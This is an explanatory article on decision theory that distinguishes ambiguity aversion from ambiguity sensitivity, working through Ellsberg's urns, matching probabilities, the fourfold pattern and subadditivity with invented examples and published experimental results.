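# Ambiguity aversion and ambiguity sensitivity: how the two differ and how surveys measure each

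## Known odds, unknown odds and Ellsberg's bets

Ambiguity aversion and ambiguity sensitivity describe how people choose when they do not know the relevant probabilities. Decision theorists call this condition ambiguity and use "risk" for known probabilities, such as those of a fair coin or a roulette wheel. Most economic decisions involve ambiguity. For example, an investor does not know the probability that a share portfolio will gain value by next summer. An ambiguity-averse person prefers betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones. Ambiguity sensitivity is how much a person's willingness to bet on an ambiguous event rises as the event becomes more likely. Someone with low sensitivity is a little too eager to bet on unlikely events and a little too reluctant to bet on nearly certain ones, but may have no overall dislike of unknown odds. Researchers now measure both traits in population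 surveys, often by offering small bets on a stock index.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. For decades economists doubted that the distinction affected behaviour, because a person without statistics may still act on a hunch as if it were a probability. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this idea its standard form in 1954. In his theory, subjective expected utility, a person attaches a utility U(x) to each outcome x and a probability P(E) to each event E. A bet that pays x if E happens, and nothing otherwise, is worth P(E)U(x), with the utility of nothing set at zero, and the person takes whichever bet is worth more. The probabilities are subjective because they express one person's beliefs, which may differ from another's, but they must still obey the rules of probability, so P(E) and P(not E) add to 1. An observer can infer them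 from choices. For example, someone who would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a dry day, for the same €20 prize, must think rain more likely. The theory reduces all ambiguity to risk, because a bet on a hunch of 50% is worth the same as a bet on a fair coin with the same prize.

### The two urns

Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described a pair of bets that this theory cannot accommodate. There are two urns, each with 100 balls. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also holds only red and black balls, but you have no information about how many are red; the number could be anything from 0 to 100. You bet on a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if it is that colour.

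Within either urn, people typically do not care whether they bet on red or black. Ellsberg then asked whether they would rather bet on red from the known urn or the unknown urn, and asked the same about black. By his account, most people choose the known urn both times, a small minority choose the unknown urn both times, and others are indifferent.

Suppose the majority were maximising subjective expected utility. The prize is the same in every bet, so the preferred bet must be the one with the higher probability of winning. Red and black from the known urn each have probability 0.5. The two choices then imply

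P(red from the unknown urn) < 0.5

P(black from the unknown urn) < 0.5

and the two probabilities add to less than 1. But a ball from the unknown urn is certain to be red or black, so they must add to exactly 1. No pair of numbers meets both demands. The minority run into the same contradiction from the other side, with two probabilities that are each above 0.5.

Suspicion about the unknown urn's contents cannot explain why the majority prefer the known urn for both colours. A person who fears that somebody has filled the unknown urn mostly with black balls has good reason to avoid betting on red from it, but equally good reason to bet on black from it. Ellsberg needed both colours because a preference for the known urn on one colour alone could reflect a belief about the unknown urn's contents.

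A cleverer defence of the theory lets the bettor pick the colour. If she tosses a coin to choose between red and black, her chance of winning from the unknown urn is exactly 50% whatever it contains, because an urn with n red balls gives her ½ × n/100 + ½ × (100 − n)/100 = ½. Ellsberg knew of experiments by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa that left the colour open in this way, and he ruled out the coin toss by naming the colour in each question. The argument persuades some people who hear it but not all, as the title of a later experiment shows: *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*.

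Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He collected answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", many of them from fellow theorists, and cited a supporting, almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman. Ellsberg went further by showing people that their choices broke Savage's axioms and letting them reconsider. A number of them, including Savage, kept their choices. People were still reluctant to bet on the unknown urn, though somewhat less so, when they imagined having first drawn two balls from it, one red and one black, or four balls, two of each.

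When Ellsberg asked such people what they were doing, their replies pointed to the quality of their information, a factor separate from the prizes and the relative likelihood of the events. A person can judge red and black equally likely and still think this judgement rests on very little information. Ellsberg called this quality ambiguity, and expected it to be high where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, as with the results of a research project or the performance of a new president. In a summary published through the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he describes many such people as acting conservatively without expecting the worst.

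### Sources and matching probabilities

The contradiction appears only when a person chooses between a bet on one urn and a bet on the other. Her choices within the unknown urn are consistent, and she will happily swap a bet on red for a bet on black. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, based a measurement method on this observation. They define a source of uncertainty as a group of events that the same mechanism generates. The colour of a ball from the known urn is one source, and the colour of a ball from the unknown urn is another. Next month's moves in the Dow Jones and Nikkei indices are also separate sources.

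Within one source, additive probabilities often still describe how a person ranks events, such as 0.5 for red and 0.5 for black in the unknown urn. Her willingness to bet at a given probability changes from source to source. In *Source Theory*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) call the probabilities that describe her ranking a-neutral, or ambiguity-neutral, and compare them to the beliefs of her "Bayesian twin", who shares her beliefs and her attitude to risk but treats unknown odds like known ones. From here on, P(E) denotes the ambiguity-neutral probability of event E. Ambiguity does not always make people less willing to bet. The same paper cites work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Craig Fox in which basketball fans avoided Ellsberg's unknown urn but sought out bets on basketball games.

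Ellsberg's questions show only which urn a person prefers. To measure how strongly she prefers it, an experimenter can replace red balls in the known urn with black ones, one at a time, and keep asking whether she would rather bet on red from the known urn or from the unknown urn. If she is indifferent between the urns when the known urn has 40 red balls out of 100, her matching probability for red from the unknown urn is 0.40.

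In general, the matching probability m(E) of an event E is the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds exactly as good as winning the same prize if E happens. An impossible event has a matching probability of 0 and a certain event has 1. The definition assumes that such a chance exists, and in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), fairly weak regularity conditions on preferences guarantee that it does. If the person in the example also has a matching probability of 0.40 for black, her two matching probabilities add to 0.80, while those of her Bayesian twin would be 0.50 each and add to 1.

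The definition does not require an urn. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, offered members of a Dutch survey panel €20 if, for example, an investment in the Amsterdam stock index gained value over the next six months. The alternative was a spin of a wheel of fortune that paid €20 with a stated chance. Researchers often find the matching probability for such an event with a choice list, in which the bet on the index stays the same in every row while the wheel's chance of paying rises. Here is an invented list with one person's answers.

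| Chance of €20 on the wheel | €20 if the index gains, or the wheel? |
|---|---|
| 10% | Index |
| 20% | Index |
| 30% | Index |
| 40% | Index |
| 50% | Wheel |
| 60% | Wheel |
| 70% | Wheel |
| 80% | Wheel |
| 90% | Wheel |

At 40% she still prefers the index and at 50% she prefers the wheel, so the chance that would leave her indifferent lies between the two. Researchers usually take the midpoint, here m(E) = 0.45, as Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) did in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*. In a list with steps of ten percentage points, the midpoint can be off by up to five, so a researcher who studies unlikely events needs much finer steps. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu's list for such events ran only from 0% to 5.5%, so they learned little about anyone whose matching probability was higher.

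The Dutch survey replaced the list with a chain of single choices because its designers expected the general public to find one question at a time easier. The wheel starts at even chances. The next wheel offers better odds if the respondent picks the index and worse odds if she picks the wheel. Three or four choices narrow the matching probability to an interval between 0.01 and 0.1 wide. To give respondents a reason to answer truthfully, von Gaudecker and colleagues paid out one choice, which a random number generator selected before the respondent had made any.

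Matching probabilities need not add up like probabilities, as the urn example shows, but theories of choice under ambiguity do impose a weaker rule on them, called set monotonicity. If event E lies inside event F, then m(E) cannot exceed m(F). For example, a bet that the index will gain wins whenever a bet that it will gain more than 10% wins, and it also wins on smaller gains. A person who demands better odds on the wheel in exchange for the narrower bet than for the broader one has preferred fewer ways of winning the same €20. Real respondents sometimes do this, which is a first sign that survey answers contain error.

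### Why attitudes to known risks drop out

A researcher could instead ask for the sure amount of money that is as good as the bet on the index, but this amount also depends on a person's utility for money and on how they treat known chances. Two people might both believe that the index has a 50% chance of gaining and both be indifferent to ambiguity. If the first person's utility is proportional to money, the €20 bet is worth €10 to him. If the second person's utility is the square root of money, the bet gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × √20, which equals the utility of €5. A third person might have the first one's utility but treat a known chance of 50% as if it were 40%, a common kind of distortion, and would settle for €8.

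All three have the same matching probability, 0.50, because the index and the wheel pay the same prize. A person's feelings about €20, or about gambling at a 50% chance, therefore affect both sides of the comparison equally.

The algebra takes a few lines. Let W(E) be the weight that a person gives to the ambiguous event and w(p) the weight that she gives to a known chance p. With the utility of nothing again at zero, she is indifferent between the two bets when

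W(E) U(€20) = w(p) U(€20).

Utility cancels, leaving W(E) = w(p). If she is ambiguity-neutral, she weights her own probability for the event as she would a known chance, with the same distortion, so W(E) = w(P(E)). Then w(P(E)) = w(p), and since a larger chance always gets a larger weight, p must equal P(E). Her matching probability m(E) is therefore her belief, however she distorts known chances. If m(E) differs from P(E), the difference comes from her treating unknown odds differently from known ones.

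Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu credit this result to a 2016 paper by Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker and extend it to any model of choice under risk. The result assumes that €20 is worth the same to a person whether she wins it on the index or on the wheel. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that Vernon Smith and Robert Winkler preferred to explain Ellsberg's bets through utility and keep beliefs as ordinary probabilities. On that view, the two utilities in the equation could differ, in which case they would not cancel.

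### What one number leaves open

The matching probability does not depend on risk attitudes, but it still depends on beliefs, ambiguity aversion and ambiguity sensitivity. For example, three people could each give m = 0.45 for a gain in the index for different reasons. Anna thinks a gain has a 45% chance, and ambiguity does not affect her answer. Ben puts the chance at 55% but dislikes unknown odds and takes ten percentage points off any ambiguous bet. Carla thinks the chance is only 30%. She has no general dislike of unknown odds, but her answers move only a quarter of the way from 50% towards what she believes.

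A second bet, on the index not gaining, reveals Ben's ambiguity aversion. He believes this has a 45% chance but gives 0.35, so his two answers add to only 0.80. Anna gives 0.55. Carla believes the chance is 70%, but she moves only a quarter of the way from 50% towards it, so she also gives 0.55. Her two answers add to 1, as Anna's do. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu warn that a person can appear neutral in this way if she overweights unlikely events as much as she underweights likely ones. Ellsberg's urn would not distinguish Carla from a neutral person either, because red and black each have a 50% chance and both people would answer 0.50. Interpreting a single matching probability therefore requires asking separately whether the person dislikes the unknown odds and whether her answers follow likelihood.

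## What ambiguity aversion is

Ben, the investor who takes ten percentage points off any ambiguous bet, believes that the index has a 55% chance of gaining, but he finds betting on a gain only as good as a 45% chance on the wheel. The gap between the two numbers, P(E) − m(E), measures how much he dislikes betting on event E because its odds are unknown. Li, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored*, call a positive gap ambiguity aversion for E, a zero gap ambiguity neutrality and a negative gap ambiguity seeking. A person's ambiguity aversion towards a source is the average gap over a range of its events.

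Researchers usually pair each event with its opposite, so that the ambiguity-neutral probabilities average 0.5. The average gap then ranges from −0.5, for someone whose matching probabilities are all 1, to 0.5, for someone whose matching probabilities are all 0. Index b is twice the average gap, so it runs from −1 to 1. Ben's b is 0.20.

Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion, which is a dislike of gambling even at known odds. Someone may enjoy roulette, where the odds are known, and still refuse to bet on shares, where they aren't. In *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, Epstein (1999) shows that, under his formal definition, someone can like or dislike ambiguity whether they like or dislike risk. Risk aversion cancels out of matching probabilities.

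### The complement test

Pessimism is harder to tell apart from ambiguity aversion. Suppose an investor's matching probability for a rise in the index is 0.4. She may think a rise has an even chance and dislike the unknown odds, or she may expect the index to fall. As with Ben, a bet on the index not rising separates the two explanations. If her matching probability for that bet is 0.6, her belief explains both answers. If it is also 0.4, no belief can explain both, because someone who expected a fall would value the second bet more than the first.

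The test works because the two ambiguity-neutral probabilities add to 1, whatever they are. Adding up the gaps for the two bets gives

[P(E) − m(E)] + [P(not E) − m(not E)] = 1 − m(E) − m(not E).

The right-hand side contains no beliefs. It is 0 for the investor who answers 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.2 for the one who answers 0.4 twice. If the matching probabilities add to more than 1, the result is negative, which indicates ambiguity seeking. The expression is the sum of two gaps, or twice their average, so it equals index b for this pair of events.

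The test works only if the two bets are on exact complements. "The index rises" and "the index falls" are not complements, because neither bet would pay if the index ended where it began. The test also does not show how the aversion divides between the two bets. If the investor who answered 0.4 twice thinks a rise has a 50% chance, her gap is 0.1 for each bet. If she thinks it has a 70% chance, the gaps are 0.3 for a rise and −0.1 for no rise, so she is averse to the first bet and drawn to the second.

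Researchers often ask about many bets and pay out one at random, which may also make a test understate ambiguity aversion. Suppose the wheel offers a 45% chance in both questions. The investor who answered 0.4 twice prefers the wheel in both if she considers each question separately. But she might notice that if she bets on a rise in one question and on no rise in the other, and each question is equally likely to count, she has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the index does. That beats 45%, so she chooses the index twice and looks less averse than she is. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) tested for this kind of hedging in *Randomize at your own Risk*, and their results suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices into a single problem.

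### Three definitions from theory

The complement test covers bets with a single prize. Theorists wanted a definition for any choice, including portfolios with many possible returns, but they have not agreed on one.

David Schmeidler proposed the best-known definition of ambiguity aversion in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). Suppose someone is equally happy to bet on red or on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn, and is offered a mixture of the two bets that has a 50% chance of paying out, whichever colour is drawn. The mixture has known odds, although neither bet does. Someone who always likes such mixtures at least as much as the bets that go into them is ambiguity-averse in Schmeidler's sense. An ambiguity-neutral person gains nothing from mixing, because she already regards each bet as having a 50% chance of paying out.

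In Schmeidler's theory, Choquet expected utility, a person gives each event E a weight v(E) between 0 and 1. The weights obey set monotonicity but need not add up like probabilities. A preference for mixing then amounts to a property called convexity: for any events A and B,

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

If B is "not A", the left-hand side equals 1, and the inequality requires the weights of an event and its complement to add up to no more than 1. Schmeidler assumed that people do not distort known probabilities, which makes the weights equal to matching probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that the complement test is his index of aversion, and that measuring it with matching probabilities makes this assumption unnecessary. Convexity is a much stronger condition than a positive result on the test, because it applies to every pair of events.

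Epstein took a different route, as did Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997) in *Ambiguity Made Precise*. Both adapted economists' definition of risk aversion. One person is more risk-averse than another if she chooses the sure thing whenever the other does, and a person is risk-averse if she is more so than someone who cares only about expected value. Similarly, one person is more ambiguity-averse than another if she chooses the unambiguous option whenever the other does, and a person is ambiguity-averse if she is more so than someone who is ambiguity-neutral. To apply this definition, a theorist has to decide which options are unambiguous and who counts as ambiguity-neutral.

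Epstein lets the researcher list the unambiguous events in advance, such as those whose odds appear in the description of an urn. He treats a person as neutral to ambiguity if she bases every choice on probabilities, even if she distorts them. Ghirardato and Marinacci object to a list that does not come from the person's own preferences. They treat only sure outcomes as unambiguous for everybody, and only people who maximise subjective expected utility as neutral. Comparisons with sure outcomes also reflect risk aversion, so they compare only people with the same utility function.

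These decisions lead to different conclusions about the same person. Ellsberg described another urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Epstein gives two possible sets of weights for bets on this urn. In this section, two invented people, Dora and Emil, each have one of these sets.

| Winning colours | Number of winning balls | Dora's weight | Emil's weight |
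|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| Blue | 0 to 60 | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Green | 0 to 60 | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Blue or green | 60 | 13/24 | 8/24 |
| Red or blue | 30 to 90 | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Red or green | 30 to 90 | 12/24 | 12/24 |

Dora would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or green" than on "red or blue". Each time she chooses the bet with a known number of winning balls, as people typically do with this urn, while Emil chooses the bet with an unknown number. Yet Dora's weights are not convex, because her separate weights for red and blue add up to 15/24, while her weight for "red or blue" is only 12/24. Emil's weights are convex. By the convexity definition, therefore, Emil is ambiguity averse and Dora is not. Epstein objects to later authors' use of convexity in settings without known-odds lotteries, but not to Schmeidler's original definition.

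Dora is averse and Emil is not under Epstein's definition when red and "blue or green" count as unambiguous events. Both are averse under Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition, because a neutral person who gave each colour a probability of one third would value every bet at least as highly as either of them does. Ghirardato and Marinacci defend calling Emil averse by noting that his weights for red and for "blue or green" add to only 10/24. In their theory, an averse person regards an event as unambiguous only if its weight and that of its complement add to 1, so Emil treats even these events as ambiguous, whatever is written on the urn's label.

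Emil's matching probabilities support Epstein's reading. He prefers a bet on blue to a bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, so his matching probability for blue is above 1/3. He also prefers a bet on "red or green" to a bet on "blue or green", which has a known chance of 2/3, so his matching probability for "red or green" is above 2/3. Emil is ambiguity-seeking because blue and "red or green" are complements and their matching probabilities add to more than 1. His low weights come from undervaluing known chances.

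Ghirardato and Marinacci concede that their definition counts the undervaluing of known chances as ambiguity aversion, and suggest that some readers may prefer to call the result "chance aversion". They object to Epstein's benchmark for decisions with few known odds. For example, someone faces a two-colour urn of unknown composition and gives red and black a weight of 1/4 each. Under Epstein's benchmark she can count as neutral, since she might treat all 50% chances as 25%. Ghirardato and Marinacci find it implausible that the missing information has nothing to do with her caution. A bet on a fair coin would show which explanation is right, and they agree that enough such bets separate the two. In a survey, the wheel of fortune provides these bets.

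Despite these disagreements, all three definitions treat ambiguity aversion as uniform across events. When a wheel is available and people take its chances at face value, each definition requires an averse person to have some set of beliefs P for which m(E) is no higher than P(E) for every event E, likely or unlikely. In experiments, most people do not meet this requirement.

### The fourfold pattern

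People tend to avoid ambiguity in some bets and seek it in others, depending on how likely the event is and whether it brings a gain or a loss.

| | Likely event | Unlikely event |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Aversion | Seeking |
| Loss | Seeking | Aversion |

For a loss, the matching probability is the known chance of losing €20 that seems exactly as bad as losing €20 if E happens. A high matching probability now indicates ambiguity aversion, because the person would accept a larger known chance of the loss to avoid the ambiguous one. The four cells therefore have a single cause, a-insensitivity, which means that matching probabilities respond weakly to likelihood. They are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Giving unlikely events too much weight looks like ambiguity seeking for gains and ambiguity aversion for losses.

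Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, looked for the pattern in two experiments about the movements of stock indices. They included losses, which many experiments leave out, as well as gains. Real losses are hard to arrange because few people would join an experiment that might cost them money. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu dealt with this in their study of rare events by giving subjects €300 that they could lose.

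In Baillon and Bleichrodt's experiments, subjects' choices were inconsistent with any single set of probabilities and implied all four cells of the table. Models in which a person has the same attitude throughout could not explain most of the results. Prospect theory, in which people weight events separately for gains and for losses, fit the data best. The fit was weaker for Choquet expected utility, which allows weights that are not convex, and for alpha-maxmin, which combines the worst and the best of the probabilities a person considers possible. The experiments used a stock index, an ordinary source of uncertainty, so the results show that the pattern is not limited to urns.

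Li and colleagues measured the pattern for gains in more detail, with 66 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam. An unknown urn held 100 balls in up to ten colours, and each student chose one, three or five winning colours for a prize of €500. They could bet on this urn or on a known urn with a stated number of winning balls. A choice list in steps of ten balls, then another in steps of one, located the matching probability to within one percentage point. The chosen colours then became the losing ones, which gave bets on nine, seven and five winning colours. Because the students picked their own colours and then bet against them, they had little reason to suspect a rigged urn. They also had no reason to think one colour likelier than another, so the ambiguity-neutral probability was 0.1 per winning colour.

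Four other treatments changed the prize or the source. In two, the urn determined when the students would receive money. One offered €250 either at once or after eight weeks, and the other offered a hypothetical €5,000 either at once or after ten years. Another kept the €500 prize but replaced the colours with ten Indian districts, one of which was the home of a child in a photograph. The last was a hypothetical medical choice in which one of ten viruses had caused a disease, and a cure meant living for 50 more years instead of one. The table gives the median gap between the ambiguity-neutral probability and the matching probability for three of the treatments. Negative numbers indicate ambiguity seeking.

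| P(E) | Urn, money | Districts, money | Viruses, years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.245 | −0.085 | −0.005 |
| 0.3 | −0.065 | −0.050 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.100 | −0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.430 | 0.205 | −0.005 |

The median student found a bet on one of the urn's ten colours as good as a known chance of 34.5%, more than three times the ambiguity-neutral probability of 10%. A bet on nine colours was as good as a known chance of only 47%, compared with a neutral 90%. No beliefs about the urn can make these answers uniformly averse. If a student gave every colour a matching probability of 0.345, uniform aversion would require a P(E) of at least 0.345 for each colour. Those ten probabilities would add up to at least 3.45, but they must add up to 1.

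With one winning colour, 88% of the students were ambiguity-seeking, and with nine, 97% were ambiguity-averse. At least 85% must therefore have been both, so the pattern does not come from mixing ambiguity-averse students with ambiguity-seeking ones. Careless answering could explain some of it. In the three urn treatments, students failed between 25% and 28% of the monotonicity checks, meaning that they valued a bet with more winning colours less than one with fewer.

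Index b for the urn was 0.15 when the prize was money, and 0.16 and 0.13 when it was an earlier payment, so the kind of prize made no detectable difference. The source of ambiguity did make a difference. Index b was 0.04 for the districts and 0.03 for the viruses, neither distinguishable from zero. Students who were more averse in one urn treatment also tended to be more averse in another, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.64, but aversion to the money urn was a poor predictor of attitudes to the medical choice about viruses, with a correlation of only 0.21.

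The medians for the viruses are as close to neutral as the method can produce, since its estimates always fall halfway between two whole percentages. Li and colleagues suggest that the students may have been more interested in the medical question, or may have seen an early death as a loss, and ambiguity aversion is usually weaker for losses. The district treatment is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the photograph to arouse warm feelings and always put this treatment last.

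Aversion can also change with how well off a person is. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) bases its theory on an experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido, in which roughly 40% of subjects tolerated ambiguity better when they were better off and another 40% kept the same attitude. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that prizes made no difference, because they varied the kind of prize and did not test whether students became more tolerant as they became better off.

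Even for one source and one prize, index b leaves out most of the fourfold pattern. Someone who subtracts 7.5 percentage points from the chance of winning every ambiguous bet would also have an index of 0.15, the value for the money urn. Given a choice between one winning colour in the unknown urn and a known 20% chance, she would take the known chance, while the median student would take the unknown urn. With nine winning colours against a known 60% chance, both choices would reverse, even though the two people's average dislike of ambiguity is about the same. To predict either person's choices, we also need to know how steeply their matching probabilities rise as an event becomes more likely.

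## What ambiguity sensitivity means

Researchers measure a person's ambiguity sensitivity by comparing differences in her matching probabilities with differences in her ambiguity-neutral probabilities. Suppose she thinks one event is ten percentage points more likely than another. If her matching probabilities for the two events also differ by ten points, she has full sensitivity. If they differ by only four points, her sensitivity is 0.4. Index a measures a-insensitivity as the shortfall from full sensitivity, which is 0.6 in the second case. The full name, ambiguity-generated likelihood insensitivity, distinguishes it from a similar weak response to known probabilities (Henkel, 2023, *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*).

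### Two investors with equal aversion

Two invented investors, X and Y, are equally ambiguity-averse, with b = 0.1. X responds to likelihood almost fully, with a = 0.1, and Y responds weakly, with a = 0.6. Their matching probabilities for events in the middle range are

X: m(E) = 0.9 P(E)

Y: m(E) = 0.25 + 0.4 P(E).

| P(E) | X's matching probability | Y's matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
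| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.55 |

The complement test gives the same result for X and Y. If an event has a 25% chance and its opposite 75%, each one's two answers add to 0.90. But X avoids ambiguity at all three likelihoods, while Y seeks it for the unlikely event and starts avoiding it when P(E) rises above about 0.42.

A 50-50 question, such as one about Ellsberg's two-colour urn, cannot tell these investors apart, because both answer 0.45.

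Real answers rarely lie on a straight line, so researchers use the slope of the line that fits them best:

a = 1 − Cov(m, P) / Var(P).

Var(P) is the variance of the ambiguity-neutral probabilities across the events in the study, and Cov(m, P) is their covariance with the matching probabilities, which measures how much the two move together. For Y's three answers, P(E) is 0.25 below its average, at its average and 0.25 above it, so the variance is 0.0417. The matching probabilities are 0.10 below, at and 0.10 above their own average, so the covariance is 0.0167. The ratio of the covariance to the variance is 0.4, so a is 0.6. If the events are equally likely, both the variance and the covariance are zero, and index a is undefined.

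Ben, who subtracts ten points from every ambiguous bet, has an a of 0, since subtracting a constant leaves the slope at 1. Carla, who moves only a quarter of the way from 50% towards what she believes, has an a of 0.75. Someone who gives every event the same matching probability has an a of 1. If a is above 1, a person's answers fall as events become more likely, and if it is below 0, they change by more than the person's beliefs do. The Rotterdam students who bet on up to nine of an urn's ten colours gave answers that were close to flat. A line through their median answers for the money prize has a slope of 0.18, so the corresponding a is 0.82.

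### Subadditivity

Suppose X and Y both consider four outcomes for a stock index equally likely: a large loss, a small loss, a small gain and a large gain. A bet first covers none of them, then one more at a time until it is certain to win. Each added outcome raises P(E) by 0.25, but the matching probabilities rise unevenly.

| Outcome added to the bet | Rise in X's matching probability | Rise in Y's matching probability |
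|---|---|---|
| First | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.325 | 0.45 |

For Y, an outcome matters most when it makes winning possible or certain, and much less when it only makes winning more likely. In *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, Tversky and Fox (1995) called this pattern bounded subadditivity and found evidence for it in a series of experiments. They also distinguished weak sensitivity from ambiguity aversion.

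Y's answers are subadditive, which means that his values for two unlikely events add up to more than his value for a bet that wins if either happens. He finds a bet on a small gain as good as a 35% chance of winning, and the same for a bet on a large gain, which adds up to 70%. But he finds a single bet on any gain, small or large, only as good as a 45% chance. X's answers do add up, with 22.5% for each gain and 45% for the single bet.

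The table also gives both indices. Y's first rise is 0.25 larger than a middle one, and his last rise is 0.35 larger. His index a is the sum of these two excesses, 0.60, and his index b is the last minus the first, 0.10. For X the excesses are 0 and 0.10, so both indices are 0.10. This works for any straight line m = c + sP. The first excess is c and the last is 1 − c − s, so their sum is 1 − s, which is a, and the last minus the first is 1 − s − 2c, which is b. Insensitivity (a) is therefore the total extra weight on possibility and certainty, and aversion (b) is the extra weight on certainty minus the extra weight on possibility.

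Schmeidler's convexity condition rules out Y's first excess, so by that definition Y is not ambiguity-averse, despite his positive b.

The word "bounded" is necessary because a line like Y's cannot continue to the ends. At P(E) = 0, it would give an impossible event a matching probability of 0.25. His answers must drop steeply somewhere near 0 and climb steeply somewhere near 1. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, therefore excluded comparisons in which the supposed middle step comes too close to impossibility or certainty. Their definition required only that some boundaries exist, but Wakker (1998), in *A Correction of Tversky, Amos & Peter P. Wakker (1995)*, pointed out that every set of weights would satisfy it if the boundaries were wide enough. So researchers have to choose the boundaries first, and he recommended leaving out a margin of 0.10 at each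 end.

Subadditivity can also fail when two events are more ambiguous than their union. Tversky and Wakker imagine an urn with 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100, that are red or green in unknown proportions. The chances of "even and red" and "even and green" are unknown, but the chance of "even" is known to be 50%. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might value a bet on "even" more than separate bets on "even and red" and "even and green" combined.

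Their own evidence comes from 113 stockbrokers who chose between bets on the temperature in New York at 4 pm on 1 April 1991.

| What most brokers chose | What they turned down | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 if below 60°F | $2,000 if 70°F or above | 65% |
| $5,000 if above 80°F | $2,000 if below 70°F | 58% |
| $2,000 for sure | $5,000 if below 60°F or above 80°F | 68% |

Under subjective expected utility, a bet on extreme temperatures is worth the sum of a bet on extreme cold and a bet on extreme heat. A sure $2,000 is worth the sum of a bet paying $2,000 below 70°F and a bet paying $2,000 at or above it. A broker who makes the first two choices in the table should therefore turn down the sure $2,000 in the third. But the most common pattern, at 31% of the brokers, was to make all three choices, including taking the sure $2,000. For losses, the reverse pattern was the most common, at 35%.

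### Known chances and unknown chances

The brokers' choices don't show how much of the pattern comes from unknown odds, because people also respond weakly to known chances. Tversky and Wakker cite an earlier study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which the median subject valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 in cash and a 95% chance at only $78. Someone who distorted the chances of stock-market events in exactly this way would be treating unknown odds the same as known ones, so her value of a would be 0.

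Tversky and Fox measured both responses in the same people. In three studies, they estimated the weights that subjects gave to draws from an urn with known contents and to events from other sources, such as basketball scores, the weather and weekly changes in the Dow Jones index. Tversky and Wakker report a sensitivity score for each source, calculated as 1 minus the average values of the two excesses. These scores are not yet 1 − a, because the excesses are calculated from the weights and so include any distortion of known chances.

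A short calculation separates the two. Suppose a person's weight rises with slope s₀ for a known chance and s₁ for an ambiguous event. Her matching probability is the known chance that has the same weight as the event, so it rises with slope s₁/s₀, and her a is 1 − s₁/s₀. The last column below applies this formula to the median scores. The results are only rough estimates of a, because the weights are not exactly linear and a ratio of medians can differ from the median ratio.

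| Study and source | Sensitivity to the source | Sensitivity to known chances | Rough a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Basketball play-off | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1: San Francisco temperature | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 2: Super Bowl | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 2: Dow Jones | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 3: San Francisco temperature | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 3: Beijing temperature | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Subjects were less sensitive to each of these sources than to known chances. For the Dow Jones, though, most of the shortfall from 1 was also present with known chances. Of the 40 people in the second study, 32 had a lower average score for the Super Bowl and the Dow Jones than for the urn. People with low scores for the urn also tended to have low scores for the other two sources (the correlation was 0.53), so the two kinds of insensitivity are distinct but related.

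Tversky and Fox also ran a test that needs no estimated weights. Suppose a subject finds a bet on one event as good as a known 20% chance, and a bet on a second event, which can't happen together with the first, as good as a 30% chance. If she is less sensitive to this source than to known chances, she will find a bet that one or the other will happen worse than a 50% chance. Distortions of known chances cancel out in this test too. For all five sources, subjects' choices went this way significantly more often than the opposite way.

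People can prefer to bet on a source even when they are less sensitive to it. Stanford students, who lived near San Francisco, preferred betting on that city's temperature to betting on known chances, and preferred known chances to the temperature in Beijing. Yet they were less sensitive to both cities' temperatures than to known chances. Tversky and Wakker call the liking "source preference" and the response to likelihood "source sensitivity", and point out that neither implies anything about the other. Consistent with this, Henkel found a correlation of only 0.01 between indices a and b among 126 people who bet on changes in temperature.

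In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) studied professional options traders, who price uncertain share movements for a living. The traders priced gambles with known odds at their expected value, so a 50% chance of $100 would be worth $50 to them. Yet their prices for bets on the future values of various stocks were subadditive. Distortion of known chances cannot explain this result, because the traders priced gambles with known odds correctly.

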